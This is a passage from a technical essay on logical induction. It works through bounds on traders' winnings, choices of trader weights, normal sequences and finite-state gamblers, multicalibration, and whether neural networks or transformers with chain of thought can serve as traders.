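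Suppose trader 10 waits until the deductive process reveals a theorem, then buys one share of it each day the price is 90 cents or less. It takes no risk, because the theorem is true in every world that is still plausible. It gains at least 10 cents on each purchase, so the price must be 90 cents or less on fewer than 61,440 days after trader 10 starts buying.

For trader 100, the limit is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. At a profit of 10 cents per purchase, reaching it would take about 7.6 × 10^31 purchases, so the limit places no practical restriction on a trader that makes one purchase a day.

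The limit is much more useful when a trader reinvests its profits. Suppose a trader starts with 1 dollar and finds theorems whose shares cost 90 cents before their proofs appear. Each time, it buys as many shares as it has dollars and waits for the proof. This takes 90 per cent of its money and leaves it with 10 per cent more than it had before the bet. It always keeps a tenth of its money in reserve, so its losses stay below 1 dollar. After 91 successful bets it has gained about 5,800 dollars, and a 92nd would take it past the limit for trader 10. Trader 100 can win at most 746 times by betting this way.

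This supports Kosoy's comparison with online learning, where theorems often limit a method's total errors in a similar way. The number of times a trader can win grows in proportion to the reciprocal of its weight if its stakes are fixed, but only with the logarithm of that reciprocal if it reinvests.

The limit comes from how LIA works, and the criterion alone doesn't imply it. If LIA's prices were all set to 0 for a billion days, the result would still be a logical inductor, but trader 10 could win far more than 6,144 dollars. Rob similarly said that if some version of LIA worked well in practice, he would expect the reason to be something other than the criterion.

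### Weights and the order of the list

LIA halves the weight with each step down the list, but the proof only requires the weights to have a finite total. For example, if trader k had weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 1/2^k, the weights would still add up to 1. By the same four steps, trader k's winnings on a budget of 1 dollar would then always be less than 6k(k+1) dollars. The table compares the two choices. The columns for winning bets assume that the trader reinvests as described above.

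| Trader's place k | Limit with weight 1/2^k | Winning bets | Limit with weight 1/(k(k+1)) | Winning bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 26 | $12 | 26 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 91 | $660 | 68 |
| 100 | about $7.6 × 10^30 | 746 | $60,600 | 115 |
| 1,000,000 | a number with 301,031 digits | about 7.3 million | about $6 trillion | 308 |

Both markets resist exploitation by the same class of traders, so both are logical inductors and satisfy every guarantee in the paper. For someone who can run the market for only a few thousand days, the choice of weights may matter more than whether the class also includes exponential-time traders.

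Enlarging the class can also weaken the limits for the traders already in it. Suppose LIA must also withstand exponential-time traders, and these take every second place on the list. Trader 10 moves to place 20, and with the original weights its limit rises from 6,144 dollars to about 6.3 million. A better design would divide the total weight equally between the old traders and the new ones, which would only double trader 10's limit.

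Kosoy proposed giving more weight to traders with shorter programs, on the Occam's razor reasoning that simple patterns are more likely to matter. A program of L bits, including its time limit, would have weight 1/2^L, as in Solomonoff's predictor. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1.

Under this scheme, a trader with a 1,000-bit program and a budget of 1 dollar could win up to about 6 × 10^301 dollars. But if it reinvested, it could make at most 7,291 winning bets of the type described above. Each extra bit in its program would allow about 7 more.

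These figures apply only once the trader has joined the firm. Up to about 2^1000 shorter programs could be ahead of it on the list, so if LIA admitted one trader a day, this one might not join for 10^301 days. LIA could instead admit 2^n traders by day n, so that every 1,000-bit program had joined by about day 1,000, but it would then have to run up to 2^1000 programs that day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off of this general kind between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they leave measuring it to future work.

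The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Kosoy didn't know whether two languages would give similar markets. If a translator from one language to the other takes 500 bits, a trader's program may become 500 bits longer, which reduces its weight by a factor of 2^500. For the reinvesting trader, this adds about 3,600 possible wins, however long its program is. Translation can also make a program slower, which usually leaves a polynomial-time trader in its class but might move a linear-time trader out of its class.

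Rob and Kosoy also disagreed about how LIA's list compares with *structural risk minimization*, a method for deciding how complicated a model to fit to data. The method arranges models in nested classes, such as polynomials of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. It balances how well a model fits the data against a penalty that grows with the flexibility of its class. With only ten data points, a straight line that fits fairly well may be a better choice than a ninth-degree curve that passes through every point.

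Rob argued that the order is essential to this method and comes from the mathematics, because a class's flexibility appears in the formula for the expected error. LIA's list could be in any order, so the paper's theorems have to hold even if the list starts with many nonsensical strategies.

Kosoy replied that one can turn any list of hypotheses into nested classes by taking the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. The theory would apply to these classes too, however arbitrary the list. Putting low-degree polynomials first works well because they approximate smooth functions well, and most functions people meet in practice are fairly smooth.

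On this account, whether an order of traders is good depends on what the world is like, and nobody has shown which order is good for mathematics. Rob said he would be interested in results about a particular order, which he thought would decide whether methods like LIA could work in practice.

### Every logical inductor as a market

LIA simulates a market of all the polynomial-time traders, but the criterion doesn't require a logical inductor to work this way. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a forum post, argues that any logical inductor's prices are still the prices of some market in which all these traders take part.

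The argument starts with one trader and a given sequence of prices. The post adds a second participant, who represents the rest of the market and takes the opposite side of every trade. If the trader buys one share of a sentence at 40 cents, for example, the second participant sells one share at that price. Total purchases therefore always equal total sales, and the market reproduces the given prices.

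This would work for bad prices too if the second participant could lose any amount of money, so the post gives both participants finite budgets. If the trader exploits the prices, its gains have no upper limit, and the second participant eventually runs out of money. If the prices are not exploitable and the trader's gains never exceed, say, 50 dollars, a second participant with 51 dollars can keep taking the other side indefinitely.

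To include all the polynomial-time traders, the second participant takes the opposite side of their combined order. The post requires the traders' total budget to be finite, but this is not quite enough. Suppose trader k starts with 1/2^k dollars and multiplies its money by 4^k. The budgets add up to 1 dollar and each trader's gain is finite, but trader k ends up with 2^k dollars, so the traders' combined wealth is infinite. If trader k starts with 1/8^k dollars instead, it ends up with 1/2^k, and all the traders together end up with 1 dollar. The theorem doesn't fix the budgets, so one can choose them to suit the prices.

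All logical inductors have the same polynomial-time traders. They differ only in the traders' budgets and in what the rest of the market does, which together determine the prices on any particular day. For example, a market whose prices are all 0 for the first 10^100 days has the same traders as one that learns quickly.

### No computable deadline for theorems

Even with better weights, no program can calculate a deadline for every theorem's price if the theory can describe computations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction.

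Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence and a margin of error, it would output a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence was a theorem, would always be within that margin of 1 dollar. One could then determine whether any sentence φ was a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. For margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the program's deadline on which the price of φ is still at least that far below 1 dollar.

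If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof and the second never finds anything. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1 dollar, say at 97 cents. Suppose the program gives day 80,000 as the deadline for a margin of 2 cents. On some later day the price is below 98 cents, and the second search finds that day. One of the searches always succeeds, so together they would decide which sentences are theorems. No program can do this, so the deadlines aren't computable.

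Alex, a third critic in the discussion, concluded that even in principle, one can't run a logical inductor long enough to know that its probabilities are accurate. A slow algorithm is often a first step towards a fast one, unless there is a proof that no fast one exists. He thought logical induction was in a similar position, except that the obstacle is computability as well as speed. He accepted that prices could be reasonable in other ways before they converged. But the paper's guarantees about patterns also take effect only "eventually", so he didn't think they were strong evidence that the patterns would appear in any reasonable time.

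His point about patterns is correct for computable deadlines. A family of theorems can be the same theorem repeated every day, so a program that gave a deadline for every family would also give one for every theorem.

The proposition is weaker evidence that logical induction would be slow in practice. A deadline for every theorem would have to cover theorems whose shortest proofs are extremely long. Someone who waits for proofs has the same problem, because no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. The proposition doesn't rule out useful deadlines for a narrower set of theorems.

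Changing the class of traders wouldn't help either. The proof requires only a computable market whose prices approach $1 for theorems and settle below $1 for everything else. Traders limited to O(n²) time can enforce both conditions, and markets that larger classes can't exploit meet them too.

The limits on winnings are compatible with this result because they restrict how many successful bets a trader can make, not when it makes them. After trader 10 starts buying its theorem, the price is 90 cents or less on fewer than 61,440 days, but the last of those days could come after day 10^100.

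## What do much weaker traders still guarantee?

Traders with a fixed amount of memory are far weaker than even linear-time traders. When they bet on a single stream of digits, seeing each digit before betting on the next, a constant price of 10 cents for every digit is safe from all of them exactly when every block of digits is as common in the stream as it would be in a random one.

### Gamblers with a fixed memory

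A *finite-state gambler* starts with 1 dollar and has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies how the gambler divides its capital among the ten digits and which state follows each digit. If the gambler puts a fraction B of its capital on the digit that appears, and that digit's price is α, its capital is multiplied by B/α. When every digit is priced at 10 cents, putting 10 per cent on each leaves the capital unchanged, which is the same as not betting.

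A sequence of digits is *normal* if every block of k digits has a limiting frequency of 1/10^k. For example, 7 must make up a tenth of the digits, and 77 a hundredth of the pairs. In 1972, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm proved that if a sequence is normal, every finite-state gambler that keeps betting at prices matching these frequencies loses money at an exponential rate. They also proved that if it isn't normal, some finite-state gambler reaches exponentially large sums again and again.

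The rates of gain and loss come from *Asymptotic Divergences and Strong Dichotomy* (Huang, Lutz and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a gambler with one state always bets 20 per cent of its capital on the digit 1 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Its capital doubles when a 1 appears and shrinks by a ninth otherwise. Over ten digits with a single 1, its capital changes by a factor of 2 × (8/9)^9, or about 0.69. If it starts with one dollar, it has about 2.5 cents after 100 digits with ten 1s, or about 85 dollars after 100 digits with twenty 1s.

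On a normal sequence, the rate of loss in each state is the sum over all digits a of

α(a) × log₂(α(a)/B(a)).

This sum, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero only if the gambler isn't betting. Here it is about 0.053, so the capital halves about every 19 digits.

Extra states don't help a gambler against a normal sequence. V. N. Agafonov proved in 1968 that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits that appear when the gambler is in a particular state, so the gambler faces the same odds in every state. Tossing coins doesn't help either. *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025) proves that a randomizing gambler's capital almost surely shrinks exponentially or stops changing.

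More states do help against a sequence such as 0123456789 repeated forever. Each digit has the right frequency, but only ten of the hundred possible pairs occur. A gambler with ten states can remember the last digit, put all its money on the next one and multiply its capital by ten each time. The proof by Huang and colleagues uses the same idea for any sequence that isn't normal. If blocks of three digits have the wrong frequencies, a gambler with 111 states can remember the digits so far in the current block and bet according to the blocks' actual frequencies.

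### A normal number that is easy to compute

In 1933, David Champernowne published a normal number, 0.123456789101112…, whose decimal digits are the whole numbers written in order. Because the number is normal, no finite-state gambler can make unlimited profit from constant prices of 10 cents for its digits, but a polynomial-time trader can, because it can compute each digit.

For example, the one-digit numbers fill positions 1 to 9 and the two-digit numbers fill positions 10 to 189, so position 1,000 is the 811th digit of the three-digit part. The first 810 digits of that part are the 270 numbers from 100 to 369, so the next digit is the 3 at the start of 370. On day 1,000, the trader buys a share of "the 1,000th digit is a 3" for 10 cents and gains 90 cents when the deductive process confirms it. If the trader waits for each bet to settle before placing another, it never risks more than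 10 cents.

The calculation uses only numbers with about log n digits, so even a linear-time trader can do it. A market must therefore still learn the pattern when its traders are limited to linear time, but it need not when they are limited to a fixed amount of memory.

The guarantee against finite-state gamblers is only that no gambler's winnings grow without limit. The earlier gambler that favors the digit 1 wins heavily whenever the sequence passes through numbers that begin with 1. By the end of 1,999, the sequence has 6,889 digits, of which 1,600 are 1s, and the gambler has about 10^211 dollars. By the end of 9,999, it has lost all but a minute fraction of a cent. The swings continue, and it is far ahead again at 1,999,999,999, nearly 19 billion digits in. Its capital stays below 1 dollar only from the eleven-digit numbers onwards.

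Whether pi is normal is an open question, as Carton and Perifel (2022) note in *Deterministic pushdown automata can compress some normal sequences*. So nobody knows whether any finite-state gambler could beat a price of 10 cents on each possible value of each successive digit. A polynomial-time trader can beat those prices whether or not pi is normal.

### How much extra memory makes a difference

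Research on file compression shows how much memory a machine needs to find patterns in a normal sequence. Prediction and compression are closely related because a machine that can predict the next digit can use fewer symbols to record it. A finite-state machine can compress a sequence without loss exactly when the sequence isn't normal. The table gives the results that Carton and Perifel report for machines with more memory.

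| Extra memory | Can such a machine compress some normal sequence? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| One counter | No |
| One stack, read from the top | Yes |
| Two or more counters | Yes, because the machine can then run any program |

They themselves showed that a machine with one stack doesn't need to guess. Their sequence lists all blocks of length 1, then that text backwards, then all blocks of length 2, then that text backwards, and so on. The machine adds each symbol to its stack unless it matches the one on top, in which case it removes the top symbol. The backwards text keeps matching, and the machine records a run of matches using about half as many symbols as the run contains. The proof works for alphabets of seven or more symbols. According to *Normal Sequences with Non-Maximal Automatic Complexity* (2021), the widely used Lempel–Ziv 78 algorithm can't compress Champernowne sequences,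 even though their pattern is obvious.

*Finite-state dimension* measures how predictable a sequence is to finite-state gamblers, from 0 (most predictable) to 1 (least). It is defined by taxing the gambler's capital after every bet. For a sequence over three symbols, a tax at level s divides the capital by 3^(1−s), so a lower s means a heavier tax. The dimension is the level below which no finite-state gambler can make unlimited money.

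*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) gives the example of a sequence over the symbols 0, 1 and 2 in which 1 never appears and the other two appear at random. A gambler that puts half its money on 0 and half on 2 multiplies its capital by 1.5 at each step. The tax cancels this gain when 3^(1−s) = 1.5, which gives a dimension of about 0.63. A sequence has dimension 1 exactly when it is normal. The dimension also equals the sequence's *entropy rate*, the average information per symbol measured from the frequencies of long blocks. *Product gales and Finite state dimension* (2025) gives a new proof of this equality.

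*Pushdown Dimension* proves that for every fraction d between 0 and 1, some sequence has finite-state dimension d, but its dimension is at most d/2 for gamblers who also have a stack. Weinberger proposes judging financial markets similarly, by whether prices look efficient to a participant with a given kind of machine.

### Strategies with a time limit

Jack Lutz developed a general theory of betting strategies with limited computing time, which he presents in *Resource Bounded Measure* (2011). The bets are on a sequence of bits, and each possible bit costs 50 cents. A *martingale* is a function d that gives the gambler's capital after every string of bits w. Because the bets are fair, it must satisfy

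d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1))/2,

where w0 and w1 are the string followed by a 0 or a 1. For example, a capital of 1 dollar might become 1.40 if the next bit is 1 and 0.60 if it is 0. The martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital there has no upper limit. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) uses the same definition with many different limits on time or memory.

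A set of sequences has *measure zero* for a class of strategies if a single strategy in the class succeeds on every sequence in the set. Polynomial time here means polynomial in n, the number of bits so far, as it does for the traders in logical induction. If a program can compute the nth bit of a sequence in polynomial time, a polynomial-time strategy can double its money on every bit. *Feasible Depth* notes that each such sequence therefore has measure zero on its own, but the set of all such sequences does not.

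Given any strategy that needs n² steps for its nth bet, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit on which the strategy has put less money. The strategy's capital then never rises above 1 dollar. Computing the first n bits takes about n³ steps, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time strategy with a higher exponent can compute those bits and win.

*Nondeterminisic Sublinear Time Has Measure 0 in P* (2018) explains that, in general, each time limit comes with a set of sequences that strategies can beat individually, though no single strategy can beat them all. The theory is harder to set up for much tighter limits because, for instance, a strategy limited to a fixed power of log n steps can't read all n earlier bits.

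*Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) cites a construction that combines all strategies with a time limit of t(n) steps into a single strategy that succeeds wherever any of them does and takes t(n) × n × log n steps. For a limit of n² steps, the combined strategy takes about n³ log n. No polynomial-time strategy can combine all polynomial-time strategies this way, but one that takes slightly longer, such as n^(log n) steps, can.

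A martingale that combines many strategies can also be used to set market prices. According to *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010), for every k there is a polynomial-time martingale D that does almost as well as each martingale d limited to n^k steps, in the sense that D always has at least some fixed fraction of d's capital. If the market prices each possible next bit at the proportion of D's capital that D bets on it, a trader that bets the same proportions as d at these prices, instead of at 50 cents, has capital d(w)/D(w) after the bits w. If the fraction for d is an eighth, this trader can never turn 1 dollar into more than 8.

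This derivation, which isn't in the paper, shows that prices for a stream of bits can withstand all such n^k-time strategies and still take only polynomial time to compute. LIA's exponential running time therefore doesn't come from combining many traders.

### Forecasts that pass every test in a class

*Multicalibration* replaces traders with statistical tests. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 winter days and 100 summer days, and it rains on 45 of the winter days and 15 of the summer days. The forecasts are calibrated overall, because it rained on 60 of the 200 days. A test restricted to winter days shows 15 more rainy days than predicted.

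*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives the usual definition. In round t the forecaster sees some background information x_t, announces a probability p_t, and learns the outcome y_t, which is 0 or 1. A test g gives each round a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend on both the background information and the forecast. The forecaster's error on that test is

Σ_v | Σ_{t: p_t = v} g(x_t, v) × (p_t − y_t) |,

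where v runs over the different forecasts used. The multicalibration error is the largest such error for any test in the chosen class G.

The best general methods guarantee an error of about T^(2/3) × √(log |G|) after T rounds, where |G| is the number of tests. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing rounding error against chance variation. If a forecaster knew the true probabilities and rounded them to m evenly spaced values, rounding would add a total error of up to T/m, and chance variation would add about √(mT). With a million rounds and m = 100, each error is 10,000, or about one percentage point per round.

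The number of tests affects the error much less than it affects the computing time. There are up to 2^L tests with programs of L bits, so the factor √(log |G|) in the error bound is at most about √L. Going from 100-bit to 10,000-bit programs multiplies the bound by ten. But a method that runs every test in every round, as defensive forecasting does in its basic form, may have to run 2^9,900 times as many tests.

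Tests that depend on the forecast are especially powerful. *Optimal Lower Bounds* considers outcomes drawn at random with a probability that the forecaster is told in advance. It uses three tests, which cover the rounds where the forecast is well above this probability, well below it, or close to it. A forecaster that often strays far from the probability fails one of the first two tests, while one that stays close accumulates chance errors on the third. These three tests are enough to force an error proportional to T^(2/3) over T rounds.

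Calibration under any fixed number of yes-or-no tests that ignore the forecast is no harder in this sense than ordinary calibration, where an exponent slightly below 2/3 is possible. With five such tests, the forecaster can run 32 separate calibration methods, one for each combination of tests that might apply. It can't do this if the tests depend on the forecast, because it doesn't know which combination applies until it has made the forecast. Traders in logical induction are like these forecast-dependent tests because they respond to the current price.

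Recent methods do better when the outcomes are easier to predict. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the T^(2/3) guarantee in the worst case, but whose error grows only as about √T if the outcomes come from an unchanging random process. If the probabilities change J − 1 times and are constant in between, the error is about √(JT). The algorithm needs no advance information about which case applies. It starts with a coarse grid of possible forecasts and refines it only where the data require it.

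*Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) extends this to more than two outcomes. If the true probabilities vary in s independent directions, balancing the terms in its bound gives a total error of about T^((s+1)/(s+2)). For a yes-or-no event, s is at most 1, which gives T^(2/3) again. For a decimal digit, s can be 9, which raises the exponent to 10/11. Ignoring constants, reducing the average error to 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds for a yes-or-no event and 10^11 for a digit with s = 9.

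### Tests that read the predictor's program

*Outcome indistinguishability* asks whether a test can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic version:

1. Draw a person x at random from a population.
2. Draw an outcome for x, using either the true probability or the predictor's.
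3. Show the test the person and the outcome. The test answers yes or no.

The predictor passes if, for every test in the class, the probability that the test outputs yes differs by at most ε between the two sources of outcomes.

Larger classes of tests need more data, but not much more. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 2,440 observations are enough to estimate how often each of 1,000 tests accepts real outcomes, to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. A million tests need about 3,820 observations.

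In the strongest version, tests may also read the predictor's program, and their running time may grow with its length. *Outcome Indistinguishability* proves that a suitable predictor still exists, but the bound on its size is enormous because the construction corrects one detected error at a time, and each correction can raise the size to a fixed power. If each correction squares the size, a predictor of size 1,000 grows to 10^24 after three corrections and 10^3,072 after ten. The number of corrections may be as large as a constant times 1/ε².

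These tests can compute the forecasts without defeating the predictor, because the outcomes here don't depend on the forecasts. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader that can compute the inductor's prices wins by betting on sentences about those prices.

### Agents that test hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Competing *hypotheses* each recommend an option and promise a reward for it.

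Their criterion is relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all computable ones or all 8-megabyte programs. The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also have evidence against it from testing its advice in some rounds. The total by which rewards fall short of the promises in those rounds must grow without limit.

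Suppose one option pays $1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2^t is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and the other pays a known sum. If the agent can't predict the digit, the first option is worth 50 cents on average. A hypothesis that recommends this option with an estimated payoff of 49 cents does not overestimate on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis. The agent must therefore learn to choose the first option when the known sum is 40 cents and the known sum when it is 60 cents.

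The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If they take at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. For example, if the hypotheses are limited to t² steps, t² × log log t steps are enough for the agent. Except in trivial cases, the agent can't run within the same limit as the hypotheses. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never have evidence against the hypothesis.

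This efficiency comes with delay, because the factor q(t) limits how many hypotheses the agent can consider at once. With q(t) = log log t, it could consider only four by round 1,000,000, and the tenth would join around round 10^308.

### An auction instead of a fixed point

The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues holds an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
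2. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice and takes the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis i in round t.

A hypothesis that promises 90 cents from an option that pays 50 loses 40 cents each time it wins with a full bid. It soon runs out of money and can bid only what it has left. Its total allowance grows without limit, so the agent eventually tests it again. But the allowances of all hypotheses total only about 24 dollars after a million rounds, and the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards by more than that in total.

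The auction only has to find the largest of a finite list of bids, so it avoids LIA's search for a fixed point. Hypotheses submit fixed bids instead of orders that change with the price, only one hypothesis wins, and none can bet that the agent's estimate is too high. The reward also arrives before the next round, so there are no open bets to value.

These simplifications weaken the guarantees. The agent's estimates may stay too low, and its estimates for logically related statements need not agree. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could provide the coherence of logical induction.

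### From streams to mathematical sentences

Much of this applies to a family of sentences that the deductive process settles in order. Suppose the process reveals the nth digit of pi before day n + 1. A multicalibrated forecaster can price "the nth digit is a 7" on day n, and its error after a million days has an explicit bound, which the logical induction criterion doesn't give. The bound covers only the chosen tests, and it doesn't make these prices consistent with the prices of other sentences.

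Proofs usually appear in no convenient order. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (2018) describes betting games, which relax the fixed order of a martingale by letting the gambler choose which bit to bet on next. But the gambler still learns the result of each bet immediately, while proofs can take a long time to appear. This delay prevents LIA from relying on a running total of errors. It would also prevent a multicalibrated forecaster from relying on one, and an auction from determining how much money the winner had left.

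Some guarantees would hold even if a logical market only had to resist exploitation by traders with a fixed memory. Suppose such a trader has a symbol for "today's price". It can enforce the laws of probability on prices that converge by waiting until some day s and then repeating one fixed trade, so it needs only enough states to count to s. The trader that makes prices converge is harder to fit into a fixed memory, because it may hold any fraction of a share, and that fraction depends on earlier prices.

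A trader with fixed memory cannot get theorems priced before they are proved unless something else supplies the sentences. To bet on the nth theorem of a family on day n, it must write a sentence that contains the number n. Storing n takes about log n bits, which eventually exceeds any fixed memory.

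## Would neural networks do as traders?

In an online discussion of logical induction, one participant said that the method would stay the same if the traders were neural networks with a billion parameters, but that it would not work as well. Another asked what would be lost. The reply was that a polynomial-time program can run any network of that size, but some functions need a larger network.

This is right for networks of one fixed size, but "neural networks" covers several classes of traders. The comparisons in the table follow from the definitions, and the arguments below for them are not in the 2016 paper.

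| Networks allowed as traders | Compared with polynomial-time traders | Markets that withstand all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed size, precision and memory | Much weaker | Every logical inductor, and many worse markets |
| Growing networks that one fast program writes | Equally strong | Every logical inductor |
| Growing networks with any weights each day | Much stronger | No computable market |
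| Networks that training finds | Part of the class, if training takes polynomial time | Every logical inductor, and perhaps worse markets |

### A network as a trading formula

A neural network can serve as the formula that turns prices into an order. A common type uses only addition, multiplication and maximum, all of which expressible features allow. Each node in it, called a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total or 0, whichever is larger. If the weights are rational and the inputs are prices, the output of every node is an expressible feature, and so is the output of the network.

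For example, the earlier trader that buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more needs two nodes. At a price of p dollars, it buys

1 − 100 × max(0, p − 0.49) + 100 × max(0, p − 0.51)

shares. At 50 cents this gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. At 60 cents it gives 1 − 11 + 9 = −1, so the trader sells one share.

A large network also has to fit into a reasonably short text. If a network with 20 layers of ten nodes each were written as a single nested formula, the formula would mention the inputs about 10^20 times, because each node's formula would contain the formulas of all ten nodes in the previous layer. Writing one short equation per node avoids this. Garrabrant and colleagues describe expressible features as a generalization of arithmetic circuits, in which many gates can use the same intermediate result.

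ReLU networks can't compute everything that expressible features can. Their output is a linear function of the prices on each of finitely many regions, so they can't multiply two prices exactly. But about 200 nodes are enough to compute the product to within 0.000025. Garrabrant and colleagues call their exact list of operations "somewhat arbitrary". They say the features need to be continuous, quick to write and able to detect a variety of errors in the prices.

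Some other networks are not continuous. *Transformers*, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which scores the positions in a text and combines information from them according to the scores. In the usual version, a small change in the scores makes a small change in the result, but the calculation uses exponentials, which expressible features can only approximate. In "hard" attention, only the positions with the highest score count. If two prices served as the scores, such a network could buy whenever the first was higher and sell whenever the second was, switching abruptly when one price overtook the other.

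Rounding the prices a network receives causes the same problem. If the network receives each price as one of 256 levels, it can buy at one level and sell at the next. No market can withstand every trader of this kind, for the reason given earlier about sentences that refer to their own prices. Rounding the weights does no harm, because the formula is still continuous in the prices.

### One fixed size

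Suppose the traders are all the networks with one particular wiring and a billion 16-bit parameters. There are 2^16,000,000,000 of them, which is a finite number. Suppose also that each network has a fixed amount of memory and receives no new information from day to day. Its orders must eventually repeat in a cycle. With 10 bits of memory, it has 1,024 possible states, so it must return to an earlier state by day 1,025.

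Each network, and the class as a whole, can therefore trade only finitely many sentences. A market could price all remaining sentences at $0 on odd days and $1 on even days forever, and no trader in the class would buy or sell one. The guarantee that prices converge fails for these sentences.

The proof of convergence also fails for the sentences that the networks do trade. It requires a trader for every sentence and every pair of levels that the sentence's price might keep crossing. A finite class has traders for only finitely many such pairs, so a price could keep swinging within a range too narrow for any of those traders to exploit.

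The loss is therefore larger than the phrase "would not work as well" suggests. A finite class does have one advantage over the polynomial-time class. If the market eventually corrects the error that each trader profits from, then it corrects all these errors by some fixed date, because there are only finitely many traders.

That date may be of little use. If LIA weighted every network in the class equally, each would have a weight of 1/2^16,000,000,000. By the same calculation as for program lengths, a network that reinvests its profits and gains 10 per cent on each bet could win about 116 billion times. At one bet a day, that many wins would take more than 300 million years.

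The remark about functions that need a larger network included the caveat that it might not hold if one could choose any nonlinearity, the function that each node applies to its total. For example, the nonlinearity could equal 1 at every whole number n for which the nth program halts and 0 at every other whole number, and a single node would then solve the halting problem. Limiting the number of parameters therefore restricts the traders only if the nonlinearity is simple.

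### Transformers that write before they answer

A language model with a fixed number of parameters can still use text as a memory that grows, by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. This process is called *chain of thought*. With it, the number of parameters no longer limits the length of the calculations the model can carry out.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this adds. The table gives its main results for yes-or-no questions about an input of length n. Precision is the number of bits the transformer uses for each number in its calculations.

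| Steps written first | Precision | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed | Only problems in the class AC⁰ |
| None, or about log n | About log n bits | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Up to a multiple of n | About log n bits | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | About log n bits | Exactly what a computer can decide in polynomial time |
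| No limit | About log n bits | Anything a computer can decide |

AC⁰ and TC⁰ are classes of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. AC⁰ circuits use only "and", "or" and "not" gates, and mathematicians have proved that they can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1. TC⁰ circuits also have gates that compute this. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, but nobody has proved it.

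Traders need to be able to count and to carry out steps in sequence. A trader that compares a price with the frequency of true sentences has to count, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do. A trader that checks its earlier bets has to run the deductive process, in which each step depends on the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do this, but a transformer can if it writes down its steps.

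The proofs show how a transformer can carry out the steps of a Turing machine. It can't store the machine's whole tape in its layers, so it writes down a record of each step: the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, it then does the following:

1. It adds up all the earlier moves to calculate where the head is.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
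3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The precision has to grow because the transformer must tell more and more positions apart, which takes 20 bits for a million positions. The exact match with polynomial time holds for hard attention that averages over the positions with the highest score. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Hard attention causes no difficulty here, because the transformer receives only the day number and writes the trader's order before the prices come in.

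One fixed transformer can act as a universal Turing machine, running any program written in its prompt. If we pair every prompt with every polynomial time limit, we get the polynomial-time traders again. These traders can all share the same parameters and differ only in their prompts and time limits.

A tighter limit on the written steps would have much the same effect as a tighter limit on running time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the set of problems that transformers can decide. A transformer limited to a fixed multiple of n steps could not write out the convergence trader's accounts in the usual way, because that takes about n log n characters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that can carry out polynomial-time computations without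 writing out steps, by passing their data through the same layers repeatedly.

Real language models have fixed precision and a limited context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Strictly speaking, they are therefore networks of fixed size, unless they can use outside memory. The theorems describe idealized models whose precision and context grow with the input.

### One program that writes every network

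If the networks can grow, and a single program writes the network for day n in time polynomial in n, the traders are already in the polynomial-time class. If the network is the trading formula, the program has written a valid strategy within the time limit. If the network calculates what to trade, the program can also run it within the limit, because a network written in polynomial time has polynomial size.

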